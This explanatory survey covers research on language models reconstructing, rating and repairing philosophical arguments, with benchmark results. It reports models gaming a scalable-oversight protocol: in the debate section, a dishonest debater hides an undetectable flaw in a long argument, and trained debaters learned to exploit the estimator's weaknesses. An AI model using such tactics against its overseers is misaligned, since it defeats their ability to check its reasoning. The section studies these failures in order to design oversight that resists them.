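Betz and Richardson trained T5, a small language model with 770 million parameters, on 21 subtasks. Each subtask produces one part of an analysis from other parts. For example, one finds the reasons in a passage, and another turns premises into formulas. The model carries out each subtask in a separate call, and a "chain" sets the order of the calls and which earlier results each one receives.

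In the "straight" chain, one call reconstructs the argument directly from the passage, and two others pick out the reasons and conclusions without the reconstruction as input. This is close to a single pass. The "hermeneutic cycle" starts with the same draft reconstruction, but the next two calls receive the draft along with the passage. A last call builds a new reconstruction from the resulting reasons and conclusions. A third chain, "logical streamlining", translates statements into formulas and back to make their structure clearer, then rebuilds the argument.

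A program generated the test passages. For each one, it assembled a valid argument from templates and then put it into prose, often leaving out premises or adding irrelevant sentences. Betz and Richardson therefore knew the intended argument behind each one, though other reconstructions could be just as legitimate.

| Method | Valid arguments | Similarity of premises to the reasons found in the passage | Score for recognizing whether the conclusion is stated |
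|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 73% | −0.08 | 0.63 |
| Hermeneutic cycle | 72% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Logical streamlining | 72% | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Best of 16 chains for each passage | about 100% | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Intended arguments | 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Rereading the passage produced more valid arguments when the passage was difficult, but not overall. It mainly helped the parts of the analysis fit together better.

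The fourth row is less impressive than it looks, because validity is easy to achieve. One can make any argument valid by adding the premise that if the stated reasons are true, so is the conclusion, and the rival reconstruction of the embryo argument comes close to doing that. Anyone could still reproduce the row's first figure, because a theorem prover can pick out a valid reconstruction without an answer key. Betz and Richardson had trained the model to turn every passage into a valid argument, even when the passage was fallacious. They found that the chains tended to disagree with each other when the original argument was invalid, but predictions based on such signs were only about 10% more accurate than chance.

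### What a theorem prover can't check

Whether line 3 of a deduction follows from lines 1 and 2 depends only on those three lines. A worker who sees nothing else can judge the inference correctly, so the pipeline can safely hide the rest of the task. It can split a long deduction into single inferences, check each one separately, and accept the deduction only if all of them pass.

Judging premises separately is harder. Suppose one worker agrees that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings, taking "human being" to mean someone with full moral status. Another agrees that an embryo is an innocent human being, taking the phrase to mean a living organism of our species. The theorem prover confirms the inference because both premises use the letter F for "innocent human being". Every check passes, but the argument may depend on an ambiguity, which is a common complaint about arguments of this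 kind. Only someone who compares the two premises can notice the ambiguity.

A worker who checks the listed premises also can't tell whether the list is complete. For example, it may matter that the embryo would otherwise be discarded, or that research on it could save lives, but omitting these points doesn't make any line of the argument false. Betz and Richardson acknowledge a related limit. Their system is given only a short, isolated passage, so it can't check whether an unstated premise is plausible or whether the author would accept it.

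### Reasons that defeat other reasons

Many ordinary arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can undermine their support for a conclusion, whereas it can't make a valid deduction invalid. In the example of the manuscript that soldiers stole from a family, the theft is a reason to return the manuscript, the later payment defeats that reason, and the threat behind the receipt restores it.

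*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) divides defeasible reasoning into twelve tasks. Most problems list facts, rules, conflicts and priorities in symbols, and a program works out the correct answer. In most tasks, the program accepts the arguments that nothing defeats, rejects any that these defeat, and repeats this until nothing changes. Half of the tasks mainly involve analysis, such as saying which claims stand. In the other half, the model must change the situation, for instance by adding a rule that overturns a claim, and the program checks whether the change works.

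They tested 18 models on 1,440 problems at 15 levels. Higher levels tend to have longer chains of reasoning and more arguments that affect each other. The table shows the share of problems that some of the models got completely right at their best setting.

| Model | All levels | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
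| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2% | 50.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Models often got most of an answer right but not all of it. When the task was to find where the support for a claim fails and which counterarguments are responsible, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit, but got only 57.5% of the problems completely right. This difference matters because someone who learns of only three of four fatal objections may answer those three and wrongly think the claim is safe.

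The models' errors were concentrated in particular problems, where a model got several things wrong at once. In 45 of 47 comparisons, models got more problems completely right than they would have if their errors were independent, so an accumulation of small independent errors does not explain the gap.

The problems also differ in how they rank conflicting arguments. Some rank an argument by its last inference alone, and others by its weakest part. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-inference problems and 71.8% of the weakest-part problems, possibly because finding the weakest part requires looking at the whole argument. But the two sets contain different problems, and on some tasks other models did better with the weakest-part rule.

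Because a program can check the answers, developers can also use the problems for training. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that involve changing the situation, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on analysis tasks. On a separate test of belief revision, the model still almost never withdrew an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it. Learning to construct successful counterarguments seems to help a model only a little in judging which arguments stand.

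The study did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones. It also tested each task separately, so it doesn't show whether a pipeline that chains the tasks would do better than a single pass. A more important limitation for philosophy is that the problems state which facts conflict and which rules take priority. In the manuscript case, a model would first have to recognize that the payment is relevant to the theft, and people could disagree about how much it matters.

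### Finding the missing piece

In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary texts, such as student essays and political debates, in which people had marked the premises, conclusions and connections between them. They removed one or two parts of an argument and asked a model to choose the missing material from five options. This gave them 112,212 questions with known answers. They prompted models directly and did not test a pipeline.

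On student essays, GPT-4o scored 49.8 out of 100 when each statement supported the next, and 35.8 when several premises supported a conclusion independently. Guessing would score about 20. On scientific papers, the same model scored 90.5 and 86.4, but those questions were easier. The wrong options were random statements from the rest of the text, and a paper contained 324 marked statements on average, compared with 15 in an essay. Many of the wrong options for papers were therefore on a different topic, so GPT-4o could rule them out.

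GPT-4o did much worse when it had to write the missing part itself. It scored 25.8 on 95 examples, even though the two experts who graded it also accepted relevant answers that differed from the original. It mostly copied or joined statements already in the text, and copying can't supply an unstated premise. The experts' agreement was only moderate (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the model dates from 2024.

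*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model first extracted the premises and conclusion of each argument, and an expert review rejected about a third of these extractions. The tested models then received either the premises or the conclusion, usually with the source passage, and had to supply the other part in a single pass. A model judge compared their answers with the reference version.

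The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match, but the scores depended heavily on format. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on questions about premises when the prompt stated how many premises to give. One reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. Models often split this into two conclusions, and the judge could then give them no credit.

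In a follow-up test, all five models scored 0.65–0.68 when each used its best prompt. These scores are optimistic because Kierans and colleagues chose the prompts after seeing the results. When all five models used the same improved instructions, their average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Not all of this improvement reflects fairer scoring, because working out how many premises an argument needs is part of reconstructing it, and someone with a new argument can't give the model that number.

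Removing the source passage made little difference and often helped. The arguments are standard, so the models could reconstruct them from what they had learned in training. The models may therefore do worse on arguments they haven't seen.

The reference answers are questionable too. One argument is that cultivating virtues that mainly concern oneself, such as prudence, isn't inherently selfish, since these virtues also benefit others. The reference answer lists the objection that virtue ethics is selfish as the first premise, though it doesn't support the conclusion. A model that left it out would lose points. The judge's grades agreed only moderately with human grades. No human experts took the test, so it's unclear what a good score would be.

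### Scoring an essay from its parts

*Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation* (Rocha, Cozman and Villata, 2026) presents a system that reconstructs and evaluates the arguments in an essay in three stages. The first identifies the claims and premises and determines which ones support or attack others. The second rates the individual arguments. The third uses formal rules to calculate the probability that the essay successfully defends its main claims, including against any objections it mentions. The stages use specialized models and a logic program rather than calls to a general language model, so the system is a pipeline in a looser sense.

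No essays came with ratings of this particular quality, so Rocha and colleagues calculated reference scores from people's ratings of the parts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they start with how well the supporting claims would establish the main claim if they were sound, and multiply this by the average soundness of those claims. In their example, the link scores 100 and the three supporting claims 100, 100 and 80, which gives 93. The essay also mentions an objection with a strength of 80 and answers it with a rebuttal of 40. Since the objection is stronger, the final score is

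93 − 80 + 40 = 53.

If the rebuttal is at least as strong as the objection, the score is instead the average of the three numbers. Oddly, this can penalize an essay for answering a weak objection. If the same essay mentioned only a weak objection (40) and gave an equally strong reply (40), it would score (93 + 40 + 40) / 3 ≈ 58, but it would score 93 if it ignored the objection.

The formula also penalizes a weak claim much less than the weakest-link rule for Ought's claim trees does. If one of three supporting claims is worthless and everything else is perfect, the essay still scores 67. That is too high if the main claim needs all three, but the ratings don't record whether it does.

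Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that testing the system on scores derived from their own definition is partly circular. They therefore also tested it on 172 ChatGPT essays that people had rated by other criteria, and report that the results align well with human judgments. They left out the truthfulness ratings for this comparison, so 37 essays that argued well for false claims counted as good. This makes sense for a measure of internal coherence, but someone deciding whether to believe an essay also needs to know whether its premises are true.

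### A flaw that nobody can find

Checking steps separately works only if people can recognize a faulty step when they look at it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this condition often failed when people debated physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

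They give an example from logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both of these:

- (1) A is true.
- (2) If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of (1) and (2) is false. The error is in (2) if A is true and in (1) if A is false, so someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step is wrong. The debater can then defend (1) and (2) in the same way with new statements, giving four steps with exactly one error. After ten rounds, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps and only one error. A judge who picks a step at random and checks it perfectly has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

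Suppose separate judges rate all 1,024 steps, one of which must be false, and can't tell which one it is. Each judge should put the probability that their own step is true at about 99.9%. A weakest-link rule would accept the argument, and multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent would give about 37%. The correct probability that all the steps are true is zero. The pipeline can get the answer wrong even when every judge's estimate is reasonable, because the estimates leave out how the steps are related.

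A debater who knows that F is false can point out that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge may not be able to tell the two cases apart. Honest arguments in the physics debates could also be long and need nearly every step to hold. Two of them had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that this method can establish trust only in arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors.

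### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the critic doesn't need to locate the flaw:

1. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims.
2. Another model, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
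4. The process repeats with that subclaim until the questions are simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points when the next level shows that an estimate was off in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when it was off in the other direction. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, but neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error is at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

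Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, hold its own against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computation. An honest prover is guaranteed to succeed only under two further assumptions. The first, provability, is that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion in its argument. The second is stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then the probability that this changes the conclusion must be at most

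ρ × ε,

where ρ should be small.

The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its steps is less stable. If each step fails 1% of the time and no two fail together, a 20-step argument fails 20% of the time, so ρ is 20. The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error.

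The protocol prevents deception partly by rejecting any argument that the prover can't find a stable way to split, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition.

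The first attempt to train models with this protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used reading comprehension questions with known answers and found that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped producing informative debates. Both models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how stronger models would behave.

For many philosophical arguments, the main difficulty is agreeing on whether a step is flawed, rather than stability. The embryo argument has two premises, so ρ is only 2. Critics can point to the second premise as a possible flaw, just as critics of Mill's proof point to the move from "desired" to "desirable", but they can't get everyone to agree that it is one.

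A book that weighs dozens of considerations about free will might be more like the drug studies. But stability only limits the effect of small errors. If a dozen thought experiments all depend on the same mistaken intuition, each gives strong but misleading support, and having twelve doesn't correct the mistake.

Provability is harder to satisfy because it requires the prover to know the correct answers to questions such as whether an embryo is a human being in the morally relevant sense. The theorem also treats the human judgment at the end of the debate as correct. Two judges who disagree about the moral status of embryos could reach opposite conclusions from the same debate, and under the theorem each conclusion would be correct for the judge who reached it.

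## Rating objections on separate scales (2025–2026)

Cooper and colleagues split the judgment of an argument into separate ratings, instead of splitting the argument itself into premises and inferences as reconstruction does. In their dataset, experts read a position, such as a case for utilitarianism, and a critique of it. They then rate the critique on seven scales, including how important the attacked claims are to the position and how well the critique refutes them.

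The dataset is based on Cooper and colleagues' view that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions, especially in context, and that one aspect of an argument is sometimes easier to assess than its overall quality. For example, a central objection to utilitarianism is that people's moral intuitions in cases like the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, but this objection always relies on intuition. The objection from infinite amounts of happiness is less central but can be very hard to argue with. Two people could agree on all of this and still give the objections different overall grades because they weigh centrality and solidity differently.

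### What the raters estimate

Each rating runs from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true, including its side remarks |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
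| Dead weight | What share of the critique adds nothing to the discussion |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one problem |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from strength × centrality and adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding |

The rubric illustrates centrality with roughly the position that Z is 75% likely because either X or Y would make it true, and each independently has a 50% chance of being true. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and Z becomes 62.5% likely, a sixth less than before. This matches the product of the two ratings (1/3 × 1/2), which measures how much of the position the critique takes away.

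Raters also have a rule for ambiguous positions, which is to consider mainly the plausible interpretation on which the critique does worst. A critique that refutes one of two equally plausible interpretations and leaves the other intact should get a very low score. The usual objection to Mill's use of "desirable" would therefore get a very low score if Millgram's reading is as plausible as the standard one, and an intermediate score if it is less plausible. Raters still have to find the rival reading and decide how plausible it is.

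The paper, dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026, covers 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the 951, and five other people rated smaller numbers. Rating a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a later version with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. In both versions, a model's ratings are judged by how closely they match the experts' ratings.

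### Why strength and centrality need the same reader

Cooper and colleagues found that raters often noticed the same fault in a critique but recorded it in different places. For example, a critic might argue that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important.

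One rater may take the critic to be arguing that approval voting fails something important. That would be very damaging if it were true, but the critic hasn't shown it, so centrality is high and strength is low. Another rater may take the critic to be arguing only that approval voting fails this particular criterion. The critic has shown that, but it hardly matters, so centrality is low and strength is high. With invented numbers:

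| Who supplies the ratings | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first rater | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The second rater | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Centrality from the first, strength from the second | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centrality from the second, strength from the first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Such cases were so common that Cooper and colleagues don't try to resolve disagreements about strength or centrality separately. They compare only the product of the two ratings, for both people and models. They kept both scales because the split helped raters think and understand each other's ratings.

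The product of centrality and strength is stable only if the same worker supplies both ratings. A pipeline that asks for them in separate calls could end up in either of the last two rows, even if both workers answer sensibly. Averaging over more workers wouldn't fix this. If half of them read the critique each way, both averages are 0.55 and the product is about 0.3, three times too high.

A designer could add an earlier call that identifies which claim the critique attacks and passes the answer to both workers. This would prevent the mismatch, but if the call identified the wrong claim, both ratings would be based on it.

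The rubric links other ratings too. If a critique attacks a central claim and a trivial one but refutes only the trivial one, its strength is very low, because strength refers to the claims that made the critique central. A worker rating strength therefore has to know what the centrality rating was based on. A critique with a correctness of 0 must also have a strength of 0.

### Getting an "ought" from Aunt Dahlia

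Many philosophers think that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to do exactly that:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that line 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because line 1 only reports a belief. Someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one. A better critique in the dataset targets line 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. Three experts rated that critique between 0.95 and 1 overall. The experts and Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken critique very differently.

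| Rating of the mistaken critique | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model matched the experts on four scales. It was right about centrality, for instance, since the position would collapse if line 1 really made a moral claim. The three wrong ratings all depend on whether line 1 does make one. The model's written reasoning even noted that line 1 describes what someone believes, but then concluded that the line smuggles in a moral claim anyway. (The experts weren't perfectly consistent either. The third gave a strength of 0.1 with a correctness of 0, which the rubric rules out.)

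One of Cooper and colleagues' measures of error shows how much a single misreading can cost. Half of it is the error in the overall rating. The other half is a weighted average of the errors on the other scales, with strength × centrality counted as one item. Compared with Emery Cooper's ratings, Claude's error on this critique is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73,

where the terms are for the overall rating, the product and correctness. The model's average on the dataset was 0.242.

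Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Including worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. Rating strength and correctness in separate calls might not help, since each call would have to interpret line 1 and could misread it in the same way. A reader might then mistake the two high ratings for independent confirmation.

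A more useful subtask would be to ask whether someone who denies all moral obligations could accept line 1. But that question is specific to this critique, and whoever writes it has already found the difficulty.

### How far the experts agreed

Raters couldn't see each other's ratings at first. When their ratings of a critique differed widely, they discussed it and could add a revised rating if someone had overlooked a point. They kept the original ratings on record.

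On 209 critiques that both had rated, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139 on the error measure above. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.208. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did.

In a more thorough test, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Their initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the person, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. The human differences are somewhat understated because the average includes each person's own final ratings.

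Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings by rereading the whole critique before she saw any other person's ratings, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult ratings by the best model judges, but she found that they helped little compared with rereading.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was about interpretation, also the most common source of hard-to-resolve disagreements elsewhere in the dataset. Another was about a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make people less free. The critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.

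In the remaining case, the position was that the state should mix ethnic groups across residential districts, relocating households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have considered this objection.

Some direct evidence also supports the premise that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Raters who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was. But there were few raters, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that others might have disagreed more. Agreement within a small group that has discussed the cases at length also doesn't show that its judgments are right.

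### Better models, but not more thinking

Cooper and colleagues based their main ranking of models on 856 pairs of critiques, each pair addressing the same position. If experts rate one critique 0.9 and the other 0.2, a model that prefers the weaker one gets an error of 0.7, and a model that rates them equally gets 0.35.

GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. The margins of error are nearly 0.02, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company.

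Part of the models' scores may come from superficial cues. In this dataset, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by Cooper and her colleagues are almost always strong, so a judge that recognized the writing style could do fairly well without following the argument.

Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was 0.015, which is within the margin of error. They guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

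Every model was prompted to think step by step, so even those without extended reasoning could write a chain of thought. The comparison therefore measures what extended reasoning adds to an ordinary chain of thought, and doesn't show that written reasoning is useless for judging critiques.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined the larger version of the dataset with two other benchmarks. The dataset, which they call LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), makes up 60% of the index.

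ACCoRD, which makes up 20% of the index, tests whether a model's answers on conceptual issues are consistent with each other. For example, one instance of a model gives the probability of A and another gives the probability of A and B together. If the second number is higher than the first, at least one is wrong. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the researchers checked by hand. The test needs no answer key, but a model can pass with answers that are wrong as long as they are consistent. It would suit a pipeline, whose workers also answer related questions without seeing each other's answers.

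The last 20% comes from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions by agents whose behaviour others can predict or who interact with near copies of themselves. These questions have objectively correct answers. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Another 130 questions ask which decision theory a model favours, but they don't count towards the index because they have no correct answers.

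As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible LMCA score is about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

The best models had almost reached the ceiling on DTBench but were still well below it on LMCA. So models can reason nearly perfectly about the parts of decision theory that have right answers and still be noticeably worse than experts at judging arguments. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA to start saturating in about a year.

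The index doesn't show whether thinking helps, because every model ran at its maximum effort. It also uses a different measure, the LMCA score, which is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high wouldn't lower a model's score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a critique rated 0.9 is good.

### A judge that writes no reasoning

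*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a test of whether a model can rate critiques without writing anything first. The model must reply with one digit from 0 to 9. In a single forward pass (one run through the network), it assigns a probability to each digit, and a program averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model puts 60% on 2 and 40% on 3, the rating is 2.4.

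Before any training, the researchers compared this method with the average of three ratings that the same model gave after writing out its reasoning. They measured both with the same kind of ranking error as in the 2025 paper.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Written reasoning seems to have helped the stronger model more, reducing Claude's error by about 23% and Qwen's by about 8%. However, the evaluation was small, and the researchers had to approximate Claude's forward pass by turning off thinking and averaging eight direct answers.

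The researchers then trained Qwen, the smaller model, on expert ratings. The training rewarded digits near the expert's rating more than distant ones. Otherwise, the model could have matched an expert's 0.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The trained model did better than the original on unseen critiques in all five data splits, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote out its reasoning.

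Most of the gain came from recognizing bad critiques, which were often written by models. In one of the five test sets, experts had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. The original model gave these an average rating of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with only 10% of equally weak critiques written by people. The trained judge rated none of the weak critiques at 0.9 or higher.

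The original model may have rated critiques highly for fluent, confident writing rather than good reasoning. The dataset could also exaggerate this problem, because its creators used model judges to select critiques, including some that those judges wrongly rated highly. The researchers had the critiques rewritten to test whether the trained judge had merely learned to give a certain style lower ratings. The trained judge's improvement persisted, so it doesn't depend on the exact wording, though the judge might still rely on cues that remain after paraphrasing.

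The trained judge did worse than the original model on the Mandarin translations of two of the five test sets. Longer training may fix this. On one test set, increasing the number of passes through the training data from 3 to 12 lowered the error from 0.0758 to 0.0532 in English and from 0.0835 to 0.0547 in Mandarin. The longer run trained on only 262 critiques.

A few hundred expert ratings can thus teach a model to judge critiques much more like an expert, without explicit reasoning steps or separate calls. The researchers didn't train a version that writes out its reasoning, which might judge even better. A bare digit also gives people no reasoning to inspect. If the judge had rated the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9, its output wouldn't have shown that it had misread line 1. Written reasoning isn't always faithful, but in that case it showed where to look for the error.

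### What a test of separate calls would need

None of these studies compares a pipeline with a single pass. The main ranking in the 2025 paper used a prompt for the overall rating alone. In the Aunt Dahlia example, one call produced all seven ratings. Cooper and colleagues don't report whether rating the other six aspects first makes the overall rating more accurate.

The dataset would make this easy to test. The same model could rate each critique in three ways: an overall rating only, all seven ratings in one call, and seven separate calls. A fourth version could specify in each separate call which claim the critique attacks, to test whether this prevents the mismatch between strength and centrality. Averaging several answers reduces noise, so the single-call versions should get as many attempts as the pipeline.

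The paper includes the full rubric, which researchers could use to write prompts for the seven ratings. If the test used only critiques written by people, a pipeline couldn't score better just by spotting model-written text. The test should also include a model that rereads the whole critique and revises its own ratings, since a second look helped Emery Cooper a great deal.

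## Defining concepts by counterexample and repair (2026)

In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, a critique never changes the position it attacks. Philosophers who accept an objection normally revise their view, and others then look for problems with the new version. A pipeline can imitate this with two kinds of model calls, one to attack a definition and one to repair it.

### Socrates and the borrowed weapon

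In conceptual analysis, philosophers try to define a concept, such as justice or knowledge, by giving necessary and sufficient conditions, which every instance meets and nothing else does. A counterexample is a case that the definition wrongly includes because it is too broad, or wrongly excludes because it is too narrow.

An early example is in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates takes Cephalus to be saying that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has received. He then raises the case of a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and asks for them back. Cephalus agrees that returning them would not be just, so the definition is too broad.

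His son Polemarchus then proposes that justice is giving people their due, which he takes to mean benefiting friends and harming enemies. Socrates replies that people misjudge each other, so someone's enemies may be good. Polemarchus adds a condition: it is just to benefit friends who are good and harm enemies who are bad. This deals with the objection, but Socrates then argues that a just person would not harm anyone. Adding another condition can't fix that, because harming enemies is half of the definition, so Polemarchus abandons the definition.

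The best-known modern case is knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional analysis, that you know something if and only if it is true, you believe it and your belief is justified. If you read the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, your belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would say that you don't know what time it is. Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963. Philosophers have proposed many repairs since, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that any of them succeeded.

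One can also keep the definition and reject the counterexample. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that philosophers do this too rarely. In his view, a good analysis agrees with most of our intuitions about cases, but it should also be simple, use theoretically significant terms and have no unacceptable consequences. For example, people who called everything that lives in the sea a fish would have thought whales were a counterexample to a biologist's definition of "fish", but their intuition was wrong. Weatherson thinks an intuition may be mistaken if saving it means replacing a simple theory with a long list of alternatives.

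### How the loop works

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models can improve definitions by counterexample and repair. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote deliberately simple starting definitions for ten nouns and ten verbs, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend".

One model instance received the concept and its definition and had to describe a concrete, realistic case that the definition got wrong. Another instance received the counterexample and revised the definition. Its instructions ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions. These two steps were then repeated on each revised definition, forming a chain. Each prompt included only the current round in half of the chains, and all the earlier counterexamples and repairs as well in the other half.

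In the mixed chains, each step went to a model chosen at random from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other chains, Claude Opus 4.5 took every step. These questions have no answer key, so Opus 4.5 also judged afterwards whether the counterexamples were valid.

| | Mixed models | Opus 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds per chain | 50 | 10 |
| Rounds in total | 6,000 | 1,200 |
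| Counterexamples judged | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Judged valid, overall | 21% | 36% |
| Judged valid, without history | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Judged valid, with history | 16.7% | 35.0% |

The overall figure for the mixed chains is higher than the figure for either of its parts, so the three figures can't all come from the same sample. Seeing the history made almost no difference.

### Longer definitions, but not better ones

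In the mixed chains, Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Later definitions tended to read like lists of special cases.

The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% in the first round to 9% in the last. With Opus alone, it was 69% in the first round, 42–50% in the next two, and 17–30% from the sixth round on.

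A decline like this could mean that the definitions were improving, since the attacking model had to produce a counterexample in every round and any counterexample to a perfect definition would be invalid. But the accuracy ratings don't suggest that the definitions kept improving after the second round. The repairing model still kept revising them, by the end mostly in response to counterexamples that Opus itself considered invalid.

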